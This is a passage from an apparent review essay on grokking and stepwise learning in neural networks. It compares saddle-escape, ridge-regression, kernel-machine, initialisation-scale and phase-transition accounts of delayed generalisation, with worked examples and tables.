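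In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the useful feature is already one of the inputs and only needs a larger weight. They name feature discovery as the next problem to study. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies a network that must find its feature among thousands of possible directions.

The task is phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their sign. Each input x consists of d random numbers, and the target is

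y = (v·x)²

where v is a hidden direction. In the simplest case the network is a single neuron, with output GeLU(w·x), that starts from a random direction. Training uses gradient descent on all n examples and the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error but grows only linearly for large ones.

The target y doesn't depend on the sign of v·x, so an input and its mirror image have the same target. Averaging the inputs therefore gives no information about v, however they are weighted by their targets. Montanari and Wang call such directions hard. They prove that, as d grows with n/d fixed, the network can't learn a hard direction in any fixed number of steps. During those steps, the network still changes and slightly overfits its training examples.

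What happens next depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, as it does at a saddle point. Montanari and Wang prove that when the number of examples per dimension, n/d, is above a threshold, the Hessian after the early fit has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector partly points along v. Below the threshold, no eigenvector at the bottom of the spectrum gives any information about v.

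The calculated threshold for the GeLU neuron is about 6.0 examples per dimension. In training runs with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, 60 at each setting, a run counted as successful if the absolute value of the cosine between w and v ended above 0.5. The success rate jumped from near zero to near one at around 6 examples per dimension. For a second activation function, the predicted threshold was 3.6, and the success rate jumped there.

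Single runs in 5,000 dimensions show how the delay depends on the amount of data.

| Examples per dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | the network never finds v |
| 10 | the test loss falls late, after about 300 steps |
| 15 | the test loss falls late, after about 100 steps |
| 50 | the network learns quickly, with a negligible generalisation gap |

A rough calculation explains why the wait is so sensitive to data. The overlap between a random starting direction and v is about 1/√d. If the overlap grows like e^(κt) as the network leaves the saddle region, it becomes large after about

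ln(d) / (2κ)

steps. Montanari and Wang likewise give an escape time of order log d. As n/d falls towards the threshold, the gap that separates the informative eigenvalue from the others shrinks to zero, and the escape takes longer and longer. In Gning and Dohmatob's model the wait is proportional to 1/q, which also grows without limit as the data become just too few.

The early fit interferes with learning the feature here as well. At the random starting point, the Hessian has an informative negative eigenvalue above a threshold of about 4.35 examples per dimension. After ten steps the threshold has risen to 5.85, and it levels off near 6.05. With 5 examples per dimension, a useful downhill direction exists at the start, but the early fit removes it before the network has moved far along it. Montanari and Wang note that, because of this initial direction, networks of moderate dimension might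 still succeed below the final threshold.

Most of the network's difficulty is in finding the direction. Montanari and Wang estimated v with the best known spectral method, which uses an eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. When they started the neuron from this estimate, it needed about a fifth as many examples. The spectral method alone can get some information about v from as little as half an example per dimension.

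These results don't establish that a hidden step causes grokking, for two reasons. First, Montanari and Wang prove that the eigenvalue threshold exists, but their argument that it controls the later stage of training is, as they say, heuristic, though their simulations support it. Second, the network never fits its training data. In an illustrative run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training and test losses both ended near 0.6, because a single GeLU neuron can't reproduce a square. Montanari and Wang use "grokking" to mean a generalisation gap that first widens and then closes. Their runs show that escape from a saddle can close such a gap late in training, but not that it does so after complete memorisation.

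Modular addition has the same three outcomes as the two simpler problems.

| Task | Too few examples | A little more than enough | Plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core and nuisance features (examples per nuisance feature) | below 1: no generalisation | 1.1: long delay | 100: no visible gap |
| Phase retrieval (examples per dimension) | 5: no generalisation | 10 to 15: delay | 50: negligible gap |
| Modular addition, p = 113 (share of all pairs) | 10–20%: none within 40,000 epochs | 30–50%: delay | 60% or more: no delay |

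In both simpler problems, the feature's growth rate approaches zero as the amount of training data falls towards the threshold. A similar slowdown could explain why the time to generalise on S5 rose so steeply when Power and colleagues removed training data. But nobody has calculated the growth rate for that network, and other theories of grokking also predict that generalisation needs a minimum amount of data.

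### Patterns with different speeds

The idea that a network fits the training data quickly and then learns a feature slowly is older than these calculations. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) proposed that a network learns many predictive patterns at different speeds, and that its performance at any moment depends on which ones it has learned. They used this idea to connect grokking with double descent, where test error falls a second time.

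In their account, both curves depend on heuristics that are learned quickly and patterns that are learned slowly but generalise well. The curves differ because of how well each kind of pattern predicts. In double descent, the heuristics already work well on unseen data, so test performance is good early on and the slow patterns later improve it somewhat. In grokking, the heuristics are nearly useless on unseen data and the slow patterns predict perfectly, so test accuracy stays low and then rises to 100%.

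The framework makes predictions about network size as well as training time. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* reports "model-wise grokking", in which generalisation arrives late as the network's capacity increases. The logistic equation for a single feature doesn't predict this.

However, the framework comes close to just redescribing the delay. If the only evidence that a pattern is slow is that test accuracy rose late, then "the network learned a slow pattern" restates the observation. With suitable speeds and patterns, the framework could describe almost any test curve. It explains the delay only if someone can work out the speed before seeing the curve. Gning and Dohmatob do this for their model, where the speed of the core feature is 2εq and depends only on the strength of the signal and the training data. Montanari and Wang can predict how much data is needed to learn a feature,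 but not yet exactly when the feature will appear.

Neel Nanda, whose team reverse-engineered a network trained on modular addition, proposed a more specific version. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, grokking is a phase change, meaning the sudden acquisition of an ability, due to limited data and regularisation. With unlimited data, the phase change would appear as a drop in both training and test loss. When data is limited, the network first lowers its training loss by memorising, and regularisation then favours the general solution over the memorised one.

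Weight decay can drive the slow learning step even when almost no training error remains, but in Gning and Dohmatob's model, leftover training error can drive it too. Nanda's explanation therefore covers runs in which the training loss is already too flat to drive much learning, but it overstates the need for regularisation.

### Feedback, present or missing

Nam and colleagues make the most explicit attempt to derive steps and grokking from one principle, which they call dynamical feedback. In the product model, each weight scales the other's gradient, and this feedback produces the steps. Yet they trace grokking to "the lack of amplification", which seems to make it the opposite of stepwise learning.

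They study the difference in a model with output

f(x) = (x/Z)·Σ aᵢbᵢ

and target Sx, where Z is a scaling constant and every aᵢ and bᵢ starts at 1 or −1. Let s = (1/Z)·Σ aᵢbᵢ be the model's slope and G = (1/Z)·Σ|aᵢbᵢ| the total strength of its hidden units. The slope changes at a rate proportional to

G·(S − s)

while G² − s² stays constant. If the slope starts at zero and the strength at G₀, then G = √(G₀² + s²) from then on.

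If G₀ is ten times the target S, G grows by only half a per cent during training, so the slope approaches its target exponentially, without a plateau. The individual weights hardly change, as in the lazy regime. If G₀ is a tenth of S, G grows tenfold, so learning starts slowly and speeds up. The equation has the same form as the one for a product of two unequal weights, with G₀ in place of the initial imbalance. Nam and colleagues call G₀/S the weight-to-target ratio, and they interpret grokking as the result of a poor initialisation that makes this ratio too large.

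The same equation covers both cases, but they need opposite conditions. Smaller starting weights lengthen a plateau and, in the lazy-to-rich account, shorten the grokking delay. This counts against inferring from the shared principle that grokking and steps should respond alike to the same change.

The explanation works better if the fast fit and the slow feature learning happen in different parts of one network. On this reading, the nuisance weights in Gning and Dohmatob's model fit the data early because they grow without feedback, and the core feature appears late because it depends on feedback between u and v. Grokking needs both processes. When all the weights of a network start small, memorising may also have to wait for feedback. The training loss then has a visible plateau, and there is no quick fit to hide the learning of the next feature. Larger starting weights make the quick fit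 possible.

Nam and colleagues can't confirm this with their own model, because they assume that training uses the whole distribution of inputs, which leaves no separate test set and so no gap between training and test loss. Once the slope reaches S, the loss is zero and learning stops, whether the slope got there quickly or slowly. The model explains how a network can fit its data lazily, but it has no later stage in which the network generalises. For that stage they rely on experiments, including those in which Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by scaling down the output.

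They also cite a transformer trained on modular arithmetic that generalised sooner when its later layers started with larger weights than its earlier ones. When layers start with unequal weights, the layer with smaller weights does most of the learning, which always makes a linear network lazy. In a network with activation functions, training mainly the last layer reuses fixed features, but training mainly the earlier layers can produce new ones. The transformer result shows that the balance between layers affects grokking, but it doesn't show that the late improvement grows in the same way as a step in stepwise learning.

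The late stage may well differ from a hidden step in networks that start with large weights. A hidden step begins near a saddle, where the useful feature is almost absent and grows in proportion to its own size. A network that has fitted its data with large weights may instead be at one of many solutions with almost no training loss. Weight decay then shrinks the leftover weights by a constant fraction per step, as in Kim's theory, and no feature has to drive its own growth. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could plot the useful feature's strength on a logarithmic scale during the delay. A hidden step would give a rising straight line that starts far below the final level, while weight decay alone would leave the feature's strength roughly constant as the other weights shrink.

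## Grokking without steps and steps without grokking

Some models grok without learning a new feature late in training or ever passing near a saddle point, and others learn in steps but can't grok. Both kinds are counterexamples to the claim that one mechanism produces the two patterns, but some weaken the claim more than others.

### A delay in linear regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model is

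f(x) = θ · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a fixed list of m features and θ is a list of m weights. The features can't change during training. The loss surface is a bowl with a single lowest point, so it has no saddles either.

An invented model with two weights shows where the delay comes from. It predicts px₁ + qx₂, and the right answer is always 0. In the training examples, x₁ is 1 or −1 and x₂ happens to be 0. In unseen inputs, both vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is therefore p² on the training data and p² + q² on the test data. If the loss is half the training error plus weight decay of strength λ, each step of gradient descent gives

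p(next) = (1 − η − ηλ)p  and  q(next) = (1 − ηλ)q

The data act on p, but only weight decay acts on q. The table shows a run with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

| Step | p | q | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 23,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

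The test error takes about a thousand times as long as the training error to fall to 0.01. In the meantime, the model only loses a random starting weight that the training data couldn't correct.

When a linear model has more weights than examples, the n examples fix θ in at most n directions, and the other directions behave like q. Kim's theory of drift under weight decay describes the same process. Xu and colleagues add a proof that covers the whole run, for random starting weights and for any target that the model can represent. Let t₂ be the first step at which the test loss falls to some level c. They prove that, with high probability,

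t₂ ≥ (1/(4ηλ)) · ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/s) + ‖θ*‖)²) ]

Here ν² is the variance of the starting weights, θ* is the target's weight vector, and s is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary least. The time to fit the training data has an upper bound that doesn't depend on λ. Halving λ therefore doubles the lower bound on t₂ without changing this upper bound, so a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. The proof requires small weight decay, many more features than examples, and enough examples for the final solution to generalise.

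In their main experiment, a model with 1,000 features learned from 100 examples, with η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ν² = 1. For these settings, a sharper version of the bounds implies that the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps and that the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. The measured times changed with each setting much as the bounds predict.

The target hardly matters in this experiment, though. Its average square is only 0.001, so a model that always output zero would have a mean squared error well below the 0.01 threshold. The theorem also covers targets that the model has to learn from the data, but the model learns those while it fits the training examples. In both cases, the model only removes leftovers in the late stage, as in run B of the opening section.

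Someone who thinks a hidden learning step causes grokking could object that ridge regression differs from the original experiments in two ways. First, using fewer examples lengthened the delay in ridge regression mainly because the model fit them sooner, whereas Power and colleagues found that it hardly changed the fitting time but greatly postponed generalisation. Second, the test loss in ridge regression falls smoothly from the start. Xu and colleagues got the familiar plateau only by counting an answer as correct when its squared error was below a threshold.

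These differences make ridge regression a poor model of grokking in modular arithmetic, but its delayed generalization still counts as grokking under the usual definition, which concerns only the delay. A stricter definition could require a newly learned feature, but then the claim that grokking always involves one would be true by definition.

### A classifier whose boundary drifts

A linear model can show delayed generalization without weight decay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a classifier that predicts the class from the sign of w · x + b. It is trained by plain gradient descent on the sum of e^(−y(w · x + b)) over the training examples, where the label y is 1 or −1. The best boundary between the two classes passes through the origin, so b should be zero.

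This loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so w keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t. Its direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Meanwhile b changes by

b(next) − b = η(A⁺e^(−b) − A⁻e^b)

where A⁺ is the sum of e^(−w · x) over the positive examples and A⁻ is the sum of e^(w · x) over the negative ones. Each step therefore moves b towards ½ ln(A⁺/A⁻).

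Early in training, all the training examples contribute to these sums. If the classes are the same size, the sums are similar and b stays near zero. Later, only the support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary, still contribute much. If one class has more of them, they pull b away from zero, which can reduce test accuracy while training accuracy stays perfect. Vedantam and colleagues call this phase "unlearning".

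The classifier recovers because b levels off while w keeps growing. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, which eventually shrinks like 1/ln t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

Like ridge regression, this model has no saddle and learns no new features. Its weights grow throughout, so a falling weight norm can't explain the delay. But its test accuracy recovers very gradually from a drop instead of rising from chance. The model seems closer to the misaligned readouts that Chou and colleagues describe on MNIST than to the sharp rises seen in modular arithmetic. Vedantam and colleagues also found the predicted movement of b in a deep network trained on MNIST.

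### Kernel machines that learn features

The next counterexample does involve sharp rises in modular arithmetic. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking in kernel machines, which have no layers and which they didn't train by gradient descent. Their predictions come from kernel regression:

f(x) = Σ αⱼ·k(x, xⱼ)

Solving a set of linear equations gives the coefficients αⱼ, so the kernel machine fits every training example exactly. Mallinar and colleagues report that such a machine with a fixed, standard kernel doesn't generalise on modular addition at all.

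They therefore let the kernel change, using a method called a recursive feature machine. One of their kernels is

k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

where the matrix M determines how much each input direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. After each fit, the method computes the average gradient outer product,

G = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs

The gradient here measures how the output changes with the input, whereas the gradient in ordinary training is taken with respect to the weights. G is large in directions that strongly affect the predictions. The method then replaces M with the matrix square root of G, refits the training data from scratch, and repeats.

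For example, suppose the fitted function of two inputs is 3x₁. Its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so G has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the new M has a 3 there. The next kernel does not depend on x₂.

On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds of this procedure, then rose sharply to 100%. The test loss was also flat at first and then fell sharply, even when Mallinar and colleagues measured it only on the output for the correct answer. The sudden rise is therefore not an artifact of measuring accuracy.

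The training loss was zero, to numerical precision, in every round, so it had no plateaus or drops and the learning can't be stepwise. In the model of core and nuisance features without weight decay, the core can grow only while some training error remains. Here the features improved with no training error, because the method updates them according to how strongly they affect the predictions.

M changed gradually while the test loss was flat. For addition, it developed blocks in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. In such a block, the entry linking a to b depends only on their difference or, in a mirrored version, only on their sum. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the blocks were from this pattern and how similar M was to its final form. Both measures improved almost linearly from the beginning.

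Further experiments show that these features are what the machine needs to generalise. A standard kernel machine generalised when its inputs had first passed through a random matrix with the same block pattern. The same kind of transformation also helped neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reach 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, compared with more than 3,000 without it.

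These results rule out several general explanations of grokking, since it can happen without gradient descent or a change in the size of a network's weights. Mallinar and colleagues also argue against explaining it by a transition from lazy to rich training, because the features improve from the first round. In the neural networks they trained for comparison, most measures of the features also began improving early, although one was delayed for addition and subtraction.

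They conclude that a general explanation can't depend on anything specific to neural networks. That is correct for an explanation meant to cover every case of grokking. But the lazy-to-rich account could still be right about the networks in which Kumar and colleagues tested it, unless all grokking has the same cause.

This experiment is more consistent with the idea of a slow feature behind a fast fit than with the linear models. The machine fits its training data immediately but generalises only once it has learned the features. The procedure also creates feedback, because a direction with a larger entry in M has more influence on the next fit, which tends to make its next entry larger too. A feature might therefore grow in proportion to its own size, through repeated complete fits instead of gradient steps.

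The published measurements don't settle whether it does. Growth of that kind from a tiny start would look flat at first, while the measured progress was nearly linear. But both measures describe the overall pattern of M, not the strength of a single feature.

Mallinar and colleagues also trained one machine on two arithmetic tasks together, and it grokked them at different times. The test results therefore improved in steps while the training loss stayed at zero.

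### Opposite effects of the starting weights

In neural networks, the strongest evidence against a common cause is that the two delays respond in opposite ways to the scale of the starting weights. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related setting in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. They divided a network's output by a number γ before computing the loss, and varied γ over a very wide range. This γ corresponds to 1/α in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, so small values make training lazy and large values make it rich.

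They tried values of γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in perceptrons, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. The networks trained on fresh images, including a million artificial handwritten digits and an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with about five million images. With large γ, the loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes with further steps later. With small γ, the networks behaved like kernel regression.

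The length of the plateau depends on the number of layers L. Early in training, networks with different large values of γ follow similar paths if time is measured as ηt/γ, where t is the number of steps. The largest learning rate that works grows only as γ^(2/L). Together, these findings imply that the number of steps spent on the plateau grows roughly as

γ^(1 − 2/L)

With four layers, increasing γ a hundredfold makes the plateau about ten times longer. With two layers, the exponent is zero, which fits the logarithmic escape time that Jacot and colleagues found for two-layer linear networks.

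Increasing γ thus lengthens plateaus, while Kumar and colleagues shortened the grokking delay by reducing α, which amounts to the same change.

Someone who favours a single mechanism could answer that the equations are the same and only the starting point differs, as in Nam and colleagues' equation for the weight-to-target ratio.

Two delays can follow from the same equations and still have different causes. Suppose a hypothetical network has starting weights of size σ. A useful feature starts at strength σ², or at 1 if σ is larger than 1, and grows by a factor of e every 1,000 steps until it reaches 1. What remains of the starting weights begins at size σ and shrinks by a factor of e every 1,000 steps. The network succeeds on test data once the feature has reached 1 and the remainder is at most 0.1.

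| Starting size σ | Steps until the feature is ready | Steps until the leftovers are small | Steps until test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,200 | 0 | 9,200 |
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 0 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 0 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 0 | 4,600 | 4,600 |

The networks with σ = 0.1 and σ = 10 take equally long, but the first delay is the time a feature takes to grow, and the second is the time leftovers from the starting weights take to shrink. The same network can therefore have two mechanisms of delay, and which one matters depends on its starting weights. In this example, the time to test success is shortest at an intermediate starting size. Finding such a minimum in a real network would suggest that it has both mechanisms, whereas a delay that only rose or only fell as the starting size increased would suggest that one of them dominates.

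*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reviews two theories of the balance between layers. *Get Rich Quick* (Kunin and others, 2024) analyses the transition from lazy to rich learning in a network only one neuron wide. Quantities that stay constant during training control the transition, much as a² − b² does in the product model, and both depth and nonlinearity speed it up. Dominé and others studied two-layer linear networks and found that both the overall starting scale and the difference in starting scale between the layers matter.

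The starting scale therefore involves more than one setting. The rule that large starting weights lengthen the grokking delay comes mainly from experiments that enlarged all the weights together. How the starting weights affect the speed of feature change probably matters more than their overall scale. This favours a single theory of both phenomena based on lazy and rich learning, but that theory would still have to explain two different delays.

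The experiments are also hard to compare because Atanasov and colleagues always used fresh data, while Kumar and colleagues needed limited data to produce grokking. Atanasov and colleagues note that large values of γ harmed performance in earlier studies that reused data, but not in their own long runs. The effect of γ with fresh data may therefore differ from its effect when data are limited.

### Grokking as a phase transition

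Physicists have proposed a different reason why features might appear suddenly. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) compare grokking with vapour condensing into water. They let training run until the network's statistics stop changing, then study how this final state depends on the number of examples, the amount of noise and the network's width, rather than how the network changes over time.

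Their training method combines gradient descent with weight decay and random noise. The noise keeps the weights moving, so the final state is a range of possible weights, some more probable than others. For each neuron, they calculate the probability of its overlap Φ with a useful direction. When the number of input dimensions d is large, this probability is proportional to

e^(−d·S(Φ))

where S is a function whose lowest points are the most likely overlaps. Suppose that S has one minimum at Φ = 0, where the neuron ignores the useful direction, and another at Φ = 1, where it has learned it. If d is 1,000 and the first minimum is lower by 0.01, a neuron is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely to be near 0 as near 1, provided that the minima are equally wide. If a little more data makes the second minimum lower by 0.01, the odds reverse. In physics, a first-order phase transition is a change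 of this kind, in which two separate minima swap places as the lowest.

Rubin and colleagues work this out for modular addition and for a simpler task with the target

y = h + ε(h³ − 3h), with h = w* · x

where w* is a hidden direction of length 1. At first, all the neurons have overlaps scattered around zero, and these change smoothly as the number of examples increases. At the transition, new minima appear near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, and some neurons move there. This reduces the remaining error, which makes it less advantageous for the others to follow. The network then contains a mixture of specialised and unspecialised neurons, like droplets in vapour. With still more data, all of them specialise.

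For the simpler task, the transition depends on one combination of settings,

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, N is the width, σ² is the strength of the noise and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. With ε = −0.3, the transition occurs at a u of about 30.2. Since u depends on n², doubling the number of examples makes it four times larger.

This theory explains why features might appear abruptly as the amount of data grows. It doesn't explain how long a network takes to learn them, because it describes only final states. The main calculation also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the generalisation effects associated with grokking. But a generalisation gap appears in their simulations with finite training sets.

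A neuron near a saddle can escape without noise because it has a downhill path from the start. Its wait depends on how far from the saddle it begins. In a first-order transition, the old state would still be a minimum, so noise would have to push the neuron over a barrier. Waiting times would vary randomly even between runs with identical starting weights, and more noise would usually shorten them. Measuring both effects could show which description fits a grokking network.

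Greenspan and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They use jumps between saddles to describe simple, highly ordered networks with tiny starting weights, in which single neurons grow one after another into parts of a recognisable mechanism. They use phase transitions to describe the collective behaviour of many neurons in noisy, high-dimensional systems. They place the modular-addition networks described by Kunin and colleagues' algorithm in the first group and grokking in networks with larger starting weights in the second. Greenspan and colleagues credit the second example to Kumar and co-authors, but the calculation by Rubin and colleagues, which they also review, fits the description of a phase transition better.

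Their argument is part of a research proposal and is based on their reading of existing theories, with no new experiment to test it. They also say that the two views aren't mutually exclusive and that one kind of learning can turn into the other. The phase-retrieval network of Montanari and Wang supports this. It has a sharp threshold in the number of examples, as in a phase transition, and above that threshold it appears to find the hidden direction by leaving a saddle during training.

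### Steps on fresh data

Atanasov and colleagues found plateaus in image networks trained on fresh data. These plateaus can't be grokking, because there is no generalisation gap when a network trains on fresh data, just as there is none when it trains on the whole addition table.

The plateaus nevertheless resemble grokking in modular addition, where the features improve before the test accuracy does. While the loss was flat, the network's kernel gradually aligned with the task, and the loss dropped only afterwards. Atanasov and colleagues call this "silent alignment". Memorisation hides the improvement in modular addition. Networks trained on fresh data have nothing to memorise, but their improvement is hidden because the output is still too small to reduce the loss much.

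Not all of these runs meet the strict definition of stepwise learning. Many have a single plateau and a single drop, and Atanasov and colleagues don't match each drop to a particular feature, whereas Kunin and colleagues did so for modular addition. Still, the loss curves show that plateaus can occur in standard image architectures with very rich training, even with unlimited training data.

Networks trained on fresh data can learn in steps without grokking, so the two patterns don't always occur together. This is consistent with the idea that grokking is a hidden learning step, which predicts steps without grokking when there is nothing to memorise. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to fill in matrices from 20% of their entries, which is a stricter test because a gap between training and test error was possible. The networks with small starting weights learned the hidden entries while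 fitting the known ones, so they didn't grok despite the limited data.
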